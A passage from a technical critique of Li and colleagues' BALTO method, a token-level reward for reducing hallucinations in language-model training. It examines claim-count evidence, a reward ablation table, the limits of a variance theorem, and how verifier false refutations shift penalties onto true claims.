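Li and colleagues give no response lengths, so the claim comparison is the best available evidence on whether BALTO shortens answers, but it is hard to interpret. If the untrained model were sampled twice, the second response would have at least as many claims as the first only slightly more than half the time, unless ties were common. The 8B model's 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval may therefore mean no shortening at all, while the 4B model's 42.1% suggests some. The measure also counts filler claims like those Amatya and colleagues found.

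Li and colleagues multiply the two percentages into a single score, with the untrained model's claim count set at 100%. The untrained 4B model gets a higher score than its BALTO-trained version on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. An automatic judge also preferred the precision-trained 4B model's financial answers to BALTO's in 57.7% of comparisons, though it favored BALTO in every other matchup they report. With Llama-3.1-8B, BALTO again had the highest share of error-free responses on both datasets tested, at 96.7% and 76.3%.

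### Changing the reward for supported tokens

The most direct test of the length incentives is an ablation on Qwen3-8B in which Li and colleagues kept the penalty at −1 and replaced the balanced reward with a fixed one. The cells have the same format as before.

| Reward per supported token | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
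| 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |
| Balanced (N⁻/N⁺) | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

As expected, penalties alone produce the fewest claims on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, and a reward of 1 produces the most, with far more errors than the balanced rule. Claim counts on ConFiQA do not follow this pattern.

These results don't establish that the reward has to balance the penalty in every response. At the hallucination rates in the pilot, the balanced reward is usually a few hundredths, so rewards of 0.3 and 1 are both many times larger. For response B, a reward of 0.3 adds up to 96, against a total penalty of 12. Li and colleagues did not test a fixed reward of about 0.04, which would show whether BALTO gains from the balancing or just from a small reward.

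### The variance theorem

Li and colleagues also argue that BALTO makes training more stable, because tokens unrelated to an error add no noise to the update. If the token gradients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a response of L tokens contributes L units of variance under GRPO with a pass/fail reward. Under BALTO, a response that contains errors contributes N⁻ + (N⁻)²/N⁺ units. For B, this is 400 units under GRPO and about 12 under BALTO.

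The simple sum ignores the fact that BALTO's advantages depend on the finished text. N⁻/N⁺ isn't known until the response ends, so the contributions of different tokens can be correlated. The absolute advantages in a response add up to at most 2N⁻. In the worst case, with all the gradients pointing the same way, the squared update could therefore reach 4(N⁻)² units. This gives the theorem's sufficient condition for lower variance, where E is the average over responses:

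4E[(N⁻)²] < L

The left side grows with the square of the response's length if the share of hallucinated tokens stays constant. At the pilot's average share of 2.77%, the condition holds only for responses shorter than about 325 tokens, and at the median of 1.87%, only below about 715. The actual limits are lower, because a few responses with many errors raise the average of (N⁻)². Response B fails the condition because 4 × 12² is 576, which is more than its 400 tokens.

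The theorem therefore doesn't cover long responses, though their variance isn't necessarily higher. The worst case is unlikely, and on RAGTruth BALTO's updates averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the response-level methods. But smaller updates aren't necessarily more reliable. Dividing every advantage by ten would cut the variance a hundredfold without changing the signal-to-noise ratio.

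A second theorem covers groups in which every response contains an error. All-or-nothing scoring provides no signal for these groups, but BALTO can still learn from them because it doesn't compare responses with one another.

### When the verifier rejects a true claim

Both theorems assume that the verifier labels every token correctly. With correct verdicts, BALTO neither rewards nor penalizes a fully accurate response. If the verifier wrongly rejects a claim in such a response, training penalizes that claim's tokens and rewards the rest of the response to balance the penalty.

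The chance of wrongly refuting at least one correct claim rises with the length of the response, which is also why long correct responses fail under all-or-nothing scoring. If the false-refute rate is 0.04 and errors are independent, the chance is 56% for a response with 20 correct claims. Such a mistake does less damage here than under all-or-nothing scoring, because most of the response keeps its reward.

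The number of tokens a false refutation penalizes depends on its cause. If the verifier misreads a figure, it may penalize only that figure. If it finds no evidence for the claim, it can't identify a particular wrong word and may penalize the whole claim. If it does this for every true claim it rejects in response B, then at the example's error rates it wrongly penalizes an average of 3.2 true claims, or 64 tokens, and correctly penalizes about 11 hallucinated tokens. About 85% of the penalty therefore falls on true claims. The balancing rule also raises the reward for each accepted token from 0.0375 to about 0.29, which strengthens the incentive to make the kinds of claim the verifier accepts most easily.

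False acceptances do less harm. A false claim that the verifier accepts gets the small reward for supported tokens if the response contains another detected error, and nothing if it doesn't. The main harm is that training fails to correct the false claim.

False refutations are probably less common on these benchmarks than in open-ended writing, because each prompt comes with the documents the response should follow, so a claim missing from them is unsupported. In ConFiQA, a claim can even be false in the real world and still count as correct. Li and colleagues suggest using the method with retrieved evidence, as FActScore and SAFE do, but they haven't tested this. At a false-refute rate of 0.15, the lowest estimate from the VeriScore audit, a biography with 20 claims, all true, would have a 96% chance of having at least one penalized.
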